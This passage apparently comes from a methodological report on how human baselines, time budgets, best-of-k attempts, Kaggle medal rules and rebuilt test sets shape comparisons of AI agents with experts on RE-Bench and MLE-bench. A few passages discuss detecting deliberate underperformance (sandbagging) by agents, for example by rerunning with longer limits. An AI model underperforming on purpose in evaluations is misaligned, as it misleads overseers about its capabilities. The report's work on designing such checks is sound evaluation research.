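Evaluators usually reduce the human scores to one number, and which number they choose can decide whether an agent appears above or below human level. Suppose ten experts score 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8. These invented scores have the same mean as METR's baseline.

| Summary | Value | Position of an agent that scores 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.64 | Below |
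| Median | 0.45 | Above |
| Best | 1.8 | Far below |
| Geometric mean | 0 | Above |

The agent outscores six of the ten experts but falls below their mean, because two excellent results raise it. Kwa and colleagues' pass mark for RE-Bench is also a mean, so if real scores are skewed like those in the example, fewer than half of the experts would reach it. The median is less sensitive to a few outstanding results, although with only ten people it can still vary considerably between samples.

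The best human score has a different weakness, which is that it rises as more people attempt the task, even if they are no more skilled. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the best of five will average about 1.1, the best of ten about 1.25 and the best of thirty about 1.45. METR deliberately uses this effect to estimate what people could do with more than eight hours, by taking the best of several people's attempts.

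The geometric mean multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the arithmetic mean is five hours and the geometric mean is four. The geometric mean doesn't work for RE-Bench scores, because a single zero makes the result zero, but it works better for completion times. Kwa and colleagues chose it because human times vary by multiples, and because it predicted the models' success better than the arithmetic mean did.

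Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise METR's average human times by about 25%, according to its January 2026 note. The measured spread in times would produce roughly that increase with three or four successful attempts per task, and an increase approaching 36% with many more.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain their choice if they summarise human results with anything other than the mean or the statistic they used for the model. This at least prevents an unexplained comparison between a model's average and the best human score. For a baseline of about ten attempts per task, publishing every score would be more useful, since readers could calculate any summary they needed.

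### Failed human attempts

METR left the attempts people gave up on out of its average task times, partly because people quit for various reasons, including pay. Using these failures properly would also have required estimating, for each task, how the chance of success grows with working time, and Kwa and colleagues did not have enough attempts for that.

Survival analysis, a statistical method, can recover some of the missing information by treating an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task would take that person more than eight hours. Suppose that three people complete a task in four, five and six hours, while two others work for eight hours and fail. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours, but the median for all five people is six hours. If only two of the five had succeeded, the median would be above eight hours, but the data would not show how far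 above.

When most attempts at a task failed, as often happened on METR's longer tasks, the human data may give only a minimum for the typical completion time, and the recorded average covers only the faster minority who succeeded. Survival analysis, which also counts unfinished attempts, would lengthen the estimates, but it normally assumes that people who stop early would have been as likely to finish later as those who continue. Someone who stops after an hour because they are lost would probably have needed much longer than the others.

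Other researchers who reuse METR's human times also adopt these choices. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, uses times from METR's HCAST collection. Each time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or the task creator's forecast if nobody completed the task. A reader who sees only the times can't tell whether everyone completed a task or most people failed it.

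RE-Bench keeps more of its poor results, because a person who works the full eight hours and achieves nothing still receives a score. However, the RE-Bench pass marks exclude people who stopped before seven hours. If nine people average 0.7 over a full attempt and a tenth quits after three hours with a score of 0, excluding the tenth raises the average from 0.63 to 0.7. This is harmless if the tenth person left for an unrelated reason, but if they were stuck, it makes experts look better than they are and an agent's shortfall look larger.

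In its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, METR excluded every attempt that ended in a server error, even when the person or agent had probably caused the error. METR warned that this could inflate agents' scores by removing careless attempts. It could also inflate human scores for the same reason.

### How many attempts would be enough

The number of attempts an evaluator needs depends on what it is estimating and how precisely. Given the spread METR measured, it would need about six successful attempts to estimate a task's typical human time to within a factor of 1.5 with 80% confidence, and about 20 to estimate it to within a factor of 1.25. To estimate an average RE-Bench score to within ±0.1, it would need about 62 attempts per task if the standard deviation is 0.4.

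Showing that an agent is below nearly all experts also takes a large group. To place the agent below the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 experts who all beat it, or 93 if one expert does worse than the agent. At 59 attempts per task, seven tasks would require 413 attempts, almost six times as many as METR collected.

The host of the Cognitive Revolution interview put the labour cost of an eight-hour human attempt at about 15 times the $123 spent on an agent's, or roughly $1,850. The 413 attempts would take about 3,300 hours of expert work and, at that rate, cost about $760,000 in pay alone. Kwa and colleagues report 2,529 hours for all the human attempts they used, across RE-Bench and their two other sets of tasks.

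## Time budgets for people and for agents

An expert's score also depends on how long they have to work. METR gave people and agents the same number of hours on RE-Bench, but an hour isn't equivalent for the two. In 2024, the best agents scored far higher than the experts when both had two hours per task and far lower when both had a total of 32 hours, so the time budget can determine whether an agent appears better or worse than an expert.

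### What people and agents do with an hour

Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR's experts made little progress in roughly the first two hours, because they spent most of that time understanding the problem and reading about common approaches. Agents often wrote a first solution within three minutes and made some progress within 15. Later they tended to get stuck repeating their first approach, while the experts began to benefit from their early reading.

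Agents read and write much faster than people, but both have to wait for training runs. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the output and revises it, training and testing a model in each round. A faulty program usually crashes within seconds, while a working one takes much longer because it trains to completion. An agent that writes working code may therefore test fewer ideas per hour than one whose code keeps crashing.

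To reduce the waiting, Ko and colleagues trained a small model to predict a program's output, so that the agent had to run only some of its programs. This cut the time the agent spent running programs and improved its average result by up to 22.1% on 17 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, so waiting for results had apparently limited its performance.

A person can read or plan during a training run, but agents sometimes waste that time. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five research tasks based on recent conference papers. One agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another sent more than 55 messages checking on a job that had stalled. Both lost time by managing their experiments poorly, which could lower their scores even if their research ideas were good.

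The number of hours is also a poor guide to how much work a model does. In METR's RE-Bench tests, agents took in an average of 29 million tokens (short pieces of text) and produced half a million in an eight-hour run. Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview took in about 1.7 million tokens per MLE-bench competition, with a limit of 24 hours. The RE-Bench agents took in about 17 times as many tokens with a time limit one third as long, although the models, scaffolds and tasks differed.

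### The 2024 crossover on RE-Bench

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives METR's results at three time budgets. The last column of the table is based on Parikh's explanation of how METR calculated the human scores.

| Total time | Result in 2024 | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts | The first two hours of eight-hour attempts |
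| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher | Complete attempts by one person |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the agents | The best of four people's eight-hour attempts |

The agents used o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long out of date. Newer agents would probably stay ahead of the experts for longer, but these results still show how much the time budget can affect a comparison. An evaluator using a two-hour baseline would have had no reason to worry about underperformance, but the same agents would have fallen far short of a 32-hour baseline even if they were all making a full effort.

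The two-hour comparison is probably unfair to people. METR's experts knew they had eight hours, so it made sense for them to spend the first two learning about the problem. If METR had given them only two hours, they might have started coding sooner and scored higher.

Agents also appear to adjust to the time available. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested an agent called Malena with several time limits. The prompts were almost identical apart from the limit and the reminders of time left, but Malena's results after the same number of hours varied significantly with the total time allowed. A fair two-hour baseline would therefore need a separate group of people who knew from the start that they had two hours.

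### How best-of-k builds long budgets

METR calculated 32-hour human scores on RE-Bench tasks, although nobody in its baseline worked on a task for that long. It used best-of-k, which takes the highest score from k independent attempts and adds up their time. For each task, METR repeatedly picked four people at random from those who had attempted it, took the best score in each group, and averaged these scores.

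If a single attempt has a chance p of reaching a given score, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose 24% of expert attempts reach the reference solution. The chance that at least one of four attempts does so is 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%, even though the experts are no more skilled.

This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If experts reached the reference solution in 48% of attempts on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average for single attempts would still be 24%. But four attempts per task would produce at least one success on only 46% of tasks on average, because repetition doesn't help on tasks where nobody succeeds.

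Four people working for a day each can do quite different things from one person working for four days. All four have to learn about the task, which might take eight of their combined 32 hours, and none of them can build on what the others have learned. A single person would only have to learn about the task once, would remember which experiments had failed, and could start longer training runs.

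However, four people are likely to have a wider range of ideas than one, and taking the best score favours the most skilled or luckiest of them. An average expert who chose a bad approach might make little progress even in four days. METR has no data from people who worked for that long, so nobody knows whether its 32-hour score is higher or lower than one expert would achieve in 32 hours.

At 64 hours, the human score is the best of eight people's attempts. If METR randomly picked eight of ten people who attempted a task, the top scorer would be among them 80% of the time. One exceptional person could therefore largely determine the human score at this budget.

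Evaluators can also divide an agent's time into shorter attempts. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Parikh said that 16 half-hour attempts produced much better results than one eight-hour attempt. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour attempts, and o1-preview with two-hour attempts. An evaluator who had tried only eight-hour attempts would have recorded lower scores for the same models.

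Parikh said that using best-of-k requires a way to tell which attempt was best and the ability to start again from the same point. RE-Bench meets both conditions, because people and agents can see their scores and METR can reset the task. Many real tasks don't, such as those where a mistake is hard to reverse.

The discarded attempts also cost money. On RE-Bench, an agent that makes eight attempts uses eight times as much GPU time as a person who makes one. Parikh said that METR's agents often used their GPUs poorly, so part of this extra GPU time was wasted.

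Comparing experts and agents by cost gives a different result from comparing them by time. The interviewer assumed a price of about $2 an hour per GPU, so eight hours on a task with six GPUs would cost $96. An expert attempt would then cost roughly $1,950, including about $1,850 for labour, and an agent run would cost roughly $220, including $123 for tokens. At those prices, one expert attempt would cost about as much as nine eight-hour agent runs.

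According to Parikh, the best agents scored about 0.6 with 64 hours, the longest time budget, while the experts averaged 0.64 in eight hours. At roughly equal cost, agents and experts would therefore have scored nearly the same in 2024, even though the experts were clearly ahead when both had 32 hours.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts on MLE-bench

The difference in time is larger on MLE-bench, where agents have 24 hours and human contestants often had weeks or months. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of more time by giving GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold 100 hours per competition. It won medals in 11.8% of competitions, up from 8.7% with 24 hours. They also raised the maximum number of candidate programs from 500 to 5,000, so the extra time may not explain the whole improvement.

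GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and then added more slowly. The total sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning program with one it wrongly rated as better. Even 100 hours is only a little over four days, so this experiment can't show what an agent would achieve with as much time as a Kaggle team.

Repeated attempts had a larger effect. With o1-preview, the share of competitions with a medal rose from 16.9% for one attempt to 34.1% for eight. Chan and colleagues calculated these figures with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

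pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts the agent made at a competition, c is the number that won a medal, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all failed. If an agent won a medal in one of 16 attempts, its pass@1 for that competition would be about 6% and its pass@8 50%.

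If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would have produced at least one medal in about 77% of them. The actual figure was 34.1% because o1-preview's medals were concentrated in certain competitions. More attempts helped in competitions where it sometimes succeeded, but it probably had almost no chance in many others.

GPT-4o won medals in 17.0% of competitions when given six attempts of up to 24 hours each, and in 11.8% when given a single 100-hour attempt. Here too, repeated attempts seem more useful than longer runs, although the six attempts could take up to 144 hours in total.

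Pass@k also counts a competition as a success if any of the k attempts wins a medal, even if the agent would have submitted a different one. In the 100-hour test, AIDE had to choose which program to submit without knowing its final score, so part of the advantage of repeated attempts comes from the way pass@k counts successes.

Adding GPUs made little difference to GPT-4o, which won medals in 9.1% of competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU test and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Kaggle offered contestants a free but less powerful GPU, and many used their own hardware. Giving an agent the same equipment as a winning team would not make the comparison fairer if the agent did not use it.

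### Feedback during the contest

Kaggle contestants could also learn from their scores as they worked. In competitions that allowed five submissions a day, a team could receive about 450 public scores over three months. The public leaderboard also showed other teams' scores, so a team with a mediocre result could see that a much better one was possible, even if it didn't know how to achieve it.

Because MLE-bench's checker gives no score, an agent has to estimate its performance by setting aside some of the training data and testing its programs on that. AIDE does this for each working program and submits the one with the best result. The agent might learn that its model is 85% accurate, but not whether this would win a gold medal or come last.

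Without public scores, it is harder to tell why an agent falls short in the Kaggle rankings. The agent might stop improving its solution because it can't do any better, because its scaffold ends the run, or because it has no sign that a much higher score is possible.

According to *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's official MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out results from agents that received feedback from the test data.

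### Longer budgets since 2024

Agents have become much better at MLE-bench since OpenAI's first tests. Chen and colleagues report that their agent won medals in 70.7% of the 75 competitions with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48, a gain of four medals. They ran the agent only once with each time budget, so luck may explain part of the gain. The agent beat the median human team in 84.0% of competitions with both budgets.

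An agent can still make substantial progress after the first few hours. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions within four hours and in 54 by the end of the tests. These figures count a competition if any of the agent's recorded attempts won a medal, so they overstate what to expect from a single attempt. They still suggest that a four-hour limit would have greatly understated what this agent could do.

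Time limits and hardware also vary widely between published results. Chen and colleagues compare agents that had 12, 24 or 48 hours, on anything from one older V100 GPU to two much faster H100s. They caution that this is not a controlled comparison. An agent with a medal rate of 65% in 12 hours may be better than one with a rate of 70% in 24 hours, or it may have had a faster GPU.

Earlier practice can make a short time limit misleading too. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that an agent that builds up skills to reuse on later problems won medals in 17 of the 22 low-complexity competitions with a 12-hour limit. The 12 hours may therefore leave out some of the work behind its results, much as an expert's eight hours leave out years of training. Each of these competitions is worth 4.5 points, and the paper cautions that differences of less than five points are within the noise.

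Extra time does not always help agents. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. Its progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. Extending the best attempt on each task by another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Repeated attempts made a much larger difference. The GPT-5 agent averaged 39% of the published solution's score across the five tasks, but 76% when the researchers took the best of three attempts at each. On one task, the agent spent an average of $9.66 of its $10 allowance, so money may have limited it more than time did.

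Very short budgets can test a different skill. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes on tabular data problems, because producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are separate abilities. It records a timeout if an agent runs too far over the limit, even if it has already produced a file of predictions. Such a timeout might show poor timekeeping but reveal little about the agent's skill at machine learning.

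*AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether low scores were due to inability or lack of time. Its agents must write suitably difficult tasks for another AI model. The model Kimi K3 averaged 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. It improved most on the set of tasks where it had scored lowest, at 0.06. The extra time helped mainly by letting the agent try its tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty. The two tests also differed in some other ways, so time may not explain the entire increase.

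An evaluator who saw only the 45-minute result might have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do this work, or even suspected it of sandbagging. Rerunning the agent with more time is a useful check that requires no human baseline. If the score rises sharply, the original limit was probably too short. If it stays flat, as it did for the GPT-5 agent, the evaluator still has to determine whether the cause is limited ability, a poor scaffold or a lack of effort.

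## How Kaggle rankings become medal thresholds

Chan and colleagues turn each competition's private leaderboard into score thresholds for bronze, silver and gold. The number of teams that entered affects how demanding the thresholds are. A medal count doesn't show how narrowly an agent reached or missed a threshold.

### The medal rule

OpenAI's grading code starts from a copy of the competition's private leaderboard, saved between May and August 2024. It counts the teams and uses Kaggle's medal rule to find the lowest place that earns each medal. The score of the team in that place becomes the threshold. An agent wins a medal if its score matches or beats the bronze threshold. Any other result counts as a failure, including a file that doesn't follow the required format.

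| Teams in the competition | Places that earn gold | Silver or better | Bronze or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Best 10% | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 100 to 249 | First 10 places | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 250 to 999 | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | First 50 places | First 100 places |
| 1,000 or more | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | Best 5% | Best 10% |

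For fields of 250 or more, the last place that earns gold is

10 + ⌊N / 500⌋

where N is the number of teams and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,221 teams, N / 500 is 2.44, which rounds down to 2, so gold requires 12th place. Here is the rule applied to fields of different sizes, with every place rounded down:

| Teams | Last gold place | Last silver place | Last bronze place | Share of teams that win a medal |
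|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40% |
| 250 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| 500 | 11 | 50 | 100 | 20% |
| 999 | 11 | 50 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,221 | 12 | 61 | 122 | 10% |
| 4,539 | 19 | 226 | 453 | 10% |

Kaggle awards almost the same number of medals whether a competition has 250 teams or 999. Bronze therefore requires a top-40% finish among 250 teams but a top-10% finish among 999. The threshold for gold varies even more, from the top 10% of 50 teams to the top 0.4% of 4,539. A top-10% finish that wins gold among 50 teams wins only bronze among 1,221.

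Chan and colleagues say the thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition. This works only if larger competitions have a larger share of weak entries. If scores in every competition followed the same bell curve, the bronze threshold would be 0.25 standard deviations above the average with 250 teams and 1.28 above it with 1,000. Larger competitions may well attract more casual contestants, but the rule uses only the number of teams, so it can't adjust for a small competition full of beginners or a large one full of specialists. OpenAI also applies the rule to competitions in which Kaggle awarded no medals.

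Ties can make the medal thresholds identical. In a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams achieved a perfect score of 1.0 on AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The teams in 12th, 61st and 122nd place all had that score, so the gold, silver and bronze thresholds were all 1.0. Ko and colleagues point out that a submission scoring 0.99996 beats almost 88% of the teams but wins no medal.

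### What a random entrant would win

A medal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary contestant would achieve. One simple comparison is a random entrant, someone equally likely to finish in any place. Ignoring ties, this person beats the median team half the time, and their chance of a medal depends only on the number of teams:

- 40% with fewer than 250 teams
- 100 / N with 250 to 999 teams
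- 10% with 1,000 or more teams

Over any set of competitions, a random entrant's medal rate must therefore be between 10% and 40%. Kaggle competitions attract both beginners and professionals, so a random entrant isn't a typical engineer. But comparing results with a random entrant's still separates the effect of the medal rule from that of skill.

In the 2024 tests, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold beat the median in 29.4% of attempts and won a medal in 16.9%. A random entrant would beat the median about half the time, so o1-preview did clearly worse on that measure. A random entrant's chance of a medal depends on the number of entrants in the competition, and 16.9% is within the range of those chances, so without the field sizes we can't tell whether o1-preview won medals more or less often than a random entrant would.

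o1-preview did better than a random entrant on the low-complexity competitions and worse on the medium-complexity ones, a difference that can't be seen in its overall medal rate of 16.9%. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Chan and colleagues report a medal rate of 8.5% on the medium-complexity competitions, lower than a random entrant's would be with any number of teams. On the 22 low-complexity competitions, the model's rate was 35.9%. Ko and colleagues list the number of teams for 17 of those 22, and in these a random entrant would win a medal 19.5% of the time. Even if the other five all had fewer than 250 teams, a random entrant's rate across all 22 would be only about 24%.

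On the 15 high-complexity competitions, o1-preview won medals in 11.7% of attempts, a higher rate than on the medium-complexity ones. Smaller fields could be part of the reason, since bronze requires a much lower percentile in a field of 200 than in one of 2,000.

Agents have since far exceeded the medal rate expected of a random entrant. In early 2026, the best rate on the leaderboard among agents whose developers reported no use of leaked test answers was 61.3%.

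### Failures and gold medals

A contestant slightly below the Kaggle average would be expected to win a few bronze medals, fewer silver ones and very rarely a gold. The results of o1-preview look quite different:

| Result | o1-preview | Random entrant among 200 teams | Random entrant among 1,221 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid submission | 17.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid, but not above the median | 53.4% | 50% | 50% |
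| Above the median, no medal | 12.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Bronze | 3.4% | 20% | 5% |
| Silver | 4.1% | 15% | 4% |
| Gold | 9.4% | 5% | 1% |

More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. Gold would make up at most about a quarter of a random entrant's expected medals in a field of any size, so field size can't explain o1-preview's higher share. Its results seem to bunch at the two ends, since it usually failed to beat the median but often won gold when it won a medal.

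Chan and colleagues offer part of an explanation. Their agents could score well on competitions that well-known approaches solve, but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes. If a modern method is far better than what most of the original teams used, an agent that gets it working may score above the bronze and silver ranges, while one that doesn't may have very little to submit.

Most of o1-preview's failures to beat the median were valid submissions with poor scores. All the agents in the 2024 tests often failed to produce a valid submission, and they didn't always use the checking tool, although their instructions encouraged them to. But o1-preview made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts. Counting only these, it beat the median 35.5% of the time and won a medal 20.4% of the time. Across all attempts, it beat the median about 21 percentage points less often than a random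 entrant would, and leaving out the invalid attempts closes only about 6 points of that gap.

The rate of valid submissions does not explain the differences in medal rates between scaffolds either. GPT-4o made a valid submission in 54.9% of attempts with AIDE and 52.0% with OpenHands, but its medal rate with AIDE was about twice as high. With MLAB, 44.3% of attempts were valid and fewer than 1% of attempts won a medal.

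Newer models have produced some of the same bunching. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the 22 low-complexity competitions. Of its 21 valid submissions, 14 did not beat the median and the other seven won medals, six gold and one silver, so none fell between the median and the bronze threshold.

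Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had more evenly spread results in the same test. It beat the median in ten competitions and won medals in five of them. With only 22 competitions per model, the differences could partly be luck, and the bunching is only a tendency.

Bunching makes medal rates poor at detecting underperformance. In the 1,221-team field, an agent could fall from the 85th percentile to the 10th without changing its medal rate, because neither result earns a medal. Yet an agent could lose a medal by dropping slightly below a gold threshold that many teams share.

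### Where the medals come from

In an October 2026 paper, Ko and colleagues made a detailed count of the medals among 306 final submissions from an eight-hour test of AIDE and five modified versions of it. The modified versions choose which programs to run using predictions of their output. Each of the six versions attempted 17 of the low-complexity competitions three times, using a fairly small model to write the code.

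Of the 306 submissions, 67 (21.9%) won medals, including 31 golds. Random entrants would have won about 60 medals in the same competitions, but only about nine golds. Much like o1-preview, these agents won medals at a rate close to that of random entrants but won far more golds.

More than half of the golds came from one competition, in which entrants built programs to detect insults in online comments. It had only 50 teams, so the top five places earn gold. Seventeen of the agents' 18 submissions to it won gold. In the other competitions, the agents won medals in 17.4% of attempts, slightly less than the 18.2% expected from a random entrant.

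Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold medals, and nine produced no medals at all. Three competitions produced 46 of the 67 medals. The medal rate for this set therefore mostly reflects a few competitions, and improvement in the others doesn't change it until an agent reaches the bronze threshold. In a competition about turning written English into its spoken form, the six versions' average percentiles ranged from 2.9 to 53.9, but only one submission won a medal.

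Medals and percentiles also put the six versions in a different order:

| Version of AIDE | How it chooses what to run | Gold medals (of 51 attempts) | All medals | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Runs every program | 6 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Best-of-N | Picks the best predicted score | 3 | 9 | 39.5 |
| Sequential | Revises each program using the last prediction | 6 | 11 | 41.1 |
| Pairwise | Compares programs two at a time | 8 | 14 | 42.8 |
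| UCB | Favours good but uncertain predictions | 5 | 11 | 45.1 |
| Fusion | Combines several programs into a new one | 3 | 11 | 47.2 |

The base version won twice as many golds as Fusion, but it had the lowest mean percentile and Fusion had the highest. Four versions won 11 medals each, yet their mean percentiles differed by up to ten points. Fusion failed to make a valid submission only twice, against 11 times for the base version, and its results short of gold were better. Its 46 valid submissions that did not win gold averaged about the 46th percentile, compared with about the 36th for Pairwise, the version with the most golds.

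The gold counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. Each gold adds two percentage points to a version's gold rate, and the base version and Fusion won nine between them. If each gold were equally likely to go to either version, independently of the others, they would split the golds six to three or more unevenly about half the time. For reasons like these, Ko and colleagues use mean percentile as their main measure and report medal rates only for comparison with other work on MLE-bench.

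### Percentiles and normalised scores

A percentile is the share of human entries that a submission beats:

percentile = 100 × (teams with a worse score) / N

An agent's percentile score rises with every team it passes, so moving from the 20th percentile to the 60th counts even if it earns no medal. A percentile also has the same literal meaning in a field of 50 teams as in one of 5,000, although one field may be stronger than the other.

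The choice of competitions affects comparisons with the median contestant as much as it affects medals. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, reported that AIDE beat more than half of human contestants on a set of Kaggle competitions that Weco selected. Chan and colleagues found that models available at that time would beat the MLE-bench median only about 10% of the time, and concluded that the MLE-bench competitions were harder than Weco's.

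Percentiles become unstable where human scores are close together. In the spoken English competition, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th, so a gain of less than three percentage points moves an agent past about 40% of the field. The benchmark's maintainers describe three competitions as "crowded" because the top and median scores are almost the same. In one of them, which drew 4,539 teams, a tiny change in accuracy could move an agent past hundreds of teams.

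If nearly all the teams in a crowded competition have found a good solution, the difference between a gold medal and an average result may have little practical importance. It may still reflect a lot of work, because the last small improvements are often the hardest to find.

A normalised score measures the improvement itself instead of the number of teams passed. For one of their experiments, Chan and colleagues set 0 at the score of the sample submission, the example file that comes with a competition, and 1 at the gold threshold:

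normalised score = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the agent's score, s₀ is the score of the sample submission and s₁ is the gold threshold. METR's scale for RE-Bench has the same form.

Suppose the sample submission has an accuracy of 0.50, the median team has 0.948 and the gold threshold is 0.950. An agent with an accuracy of 0.945 gets a normalised score of 0.99, even though more than half of the teams beat it. An evaluator comparing the agent with experts needs to know its percentile, but someone who only wants a working program may care more that its predictions are nearly as accurate as those of the best teams.

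Other normalised scores use no human results at all. Le, Le and colleagues (2026), in *iML*, convert each competition's result to a number between 0 and 1 and take the average:

| Type of result | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, higher is better | Use the score s unchanged |
| An error or loss, lower is better | e⁻ˢ |
| Between −1 and 1, higher is better | (s + 1) / 2 |
| No valid submission | 0 |

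This avoids the sudden jump in the cactus competition, since a score of 0.99996 receives almost full credit. However, the conversion for errors depends on the units. A program that predicts taxi fares with an average error of $3 scores e⁻³, or 0.05. The same error expressed as 300 cents would score practically zero. The measure also gives an accuracy of 0.90 the same score in every competition, whether it would have won or come last.

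Le and colleagues report that their agent averaged 0.82 on 20 of the low-complexity competitions, with a medal rate of 45%. They use the average only to compare the agent with others on the same competitions, and it is useful for that. But we can't tell from it whether the agent was close to expert level.

The scaffold still affects results under a different measure. Zhou and colleagues also tested agents on 62 other Kaggle competitions using HumanRank, a score that compares an agent's leaderboard position with those of human contestants. The same small model scored 9.6 with one scaffold and 37.7 with AIDE.

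An evaluator can check whether an agent has done worse than before in a competition by comparing the raw scores from two runs on the same test data, without converting them to medals. Chan and colleagues report raw scores as well as medals to allow this tracking within each competition, although raw scores are hard to average across competitions because the scoring rules differ.

### The nine people with 75 medals

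Chan and colleagues compare a perfect MLE-bench score with the careers of the nine people who have won medals in 75 competitions. But an agent's score is the share of its attempts that win a medal, whereas the nine people qualified by their total number of medals. Someone who won medals in 75 of 375 competitions would qualify with a medal rate of 20%, while someone who won nine medals in only ten competitions would not. The number of people who qualify therefore depends on persistence and free time as well as skill.

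One of the nine, who competes as lucamassaron, lists 89 medals in *Kaggle Achievements*, of which 5 are gold, 38 silver and 46 bronze. In 2024, o1-preview won an average of seven golds per run through MLE-bench's 75 competitions, more than the five Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title. Chan and colleagues caution against taking this comparison literally, because some of the competitions award no medals on Kaggle, MLE-bench's data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's, and agents often had newer technology than the original contestants.

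In one respect, a perfect score on MLE-bench would be more impressive than matching the nine people's medal totals. They could choose which competitions to enter and could win some of their medals in teams, and their totals don't count the competitions in which they won nothing. An agent with a medal rate of 100% would have to win a medal in all 75 competitions that OpenAI chose, including those on subjects a human contestant might have avoided.

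## New test sets and ageing human scores

Agents on MLE-bench don't face quite the same task as the Kaggle contestants they are ranked against. OpenAI built new test sets for most of the benchmark's 75 competitions. Kaggle rankings also barely change after a contest ends, while machine-learning tools have improved a great deal since many of the contestants submitted their work. Either difference can move an agent up or down the human ranking without any change in its ability.

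### How a new test set moves scores

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues at OpenAI couldn't use the original tests to grade agents. In most cases, they made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. At least four competitions, including the one about insults in online comments, keep their original test data because the answers are public.

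This leaves the agent with less training data than the contestants had. Suppose that a model's error falls as its number of training examples, n, rises:

error ∝ n^(−0.3)

Losing 10% of the examples then raises the error by about 3%, and losing half raises it by 23%. In a competition to detect whale calls, contestants had four days of recordings to train on, while agents have only two.

Even a 3% increase in error can matter when the medal thresholds are close together. *MLZero* (2025) lists the thresholds for a 2020 competition on plant diseases as 0.9784 for gold, 0.9747 for silver and 0.9736 for bronze. If the error is the distance from a perfect score of 1, a 3% increase would lower a result at the gold threshold to silver and leave a result at the bronze threshold without a medal.

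The new test examples may also be easier or harder than the original ones. A slice of the training data usually resembles the rest of it, while the organisers may have collected the hidden test data in another place or at another time. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found such a difference in a set of children's chest X-rays that isn't part of MLE-bench. Within the training data, properties of the image files were nearly enough to identify pneumonia without the images themselves, but this shortcut failed on the official test set. In a contest with the same flaw, an agent tested on a slice of the training data could get credit for a shortcut that wouldn't have worked for the human contestants, who were scored on the hidden test data.

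Chan and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing competitions whose training and test data came from the same distribution. They also copied the design of some original tests. For instance, in a competition to predict what H&M customers would buy, the original test covered the week after the training data ended, so the new one covers the last week of the training data. Purchases in that week could still be easier or harder to predict than those in the original test week.

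Chan and colleagues say on the benchmark's public page that the test set for a speech recognition competition has a much larger range of correct answers than it should, which probably makes the competition harder. The same speakers can also appear in the training and test data, which probably makes it easier.

### Tests with one, three or five samples

Some of the new test sets are tiny:

| Competition | Contestants' training data | Original test | Agents' training data | New test |
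|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find ink in ancient scrolls (Vesuvius) | 3 samples | 2 samples | 2 samples | 1 sample |
| Find structures in kidney images | 8 samples | About 10 samples | 5 samples | 3 samples |
| Locate a smartphone precisely | 41 dates | 41 dates | 36 dates | 5 dates |

Each sample contains a lot of data. The single Vesuvius sample has a great many points where the agent must decide whether there is ink, but they all come from the same object, so they are far from independent. By the formula used earlier for correlated tasks, a million points with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

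Suppose that a method's score varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of s. If one test has a randomly chosen samples and another has b, the difference between the method's scores on the two tests has a standard deviation of

s √(1/a + 1/b)

If s is 0.1, this is about 0.12 for the ink task, 0.07 for the kidney task and 0.05 for the smartphone task. An agent that exactly reproduced a winning method could therefore score well below the winner only because its one ink sample was hard.

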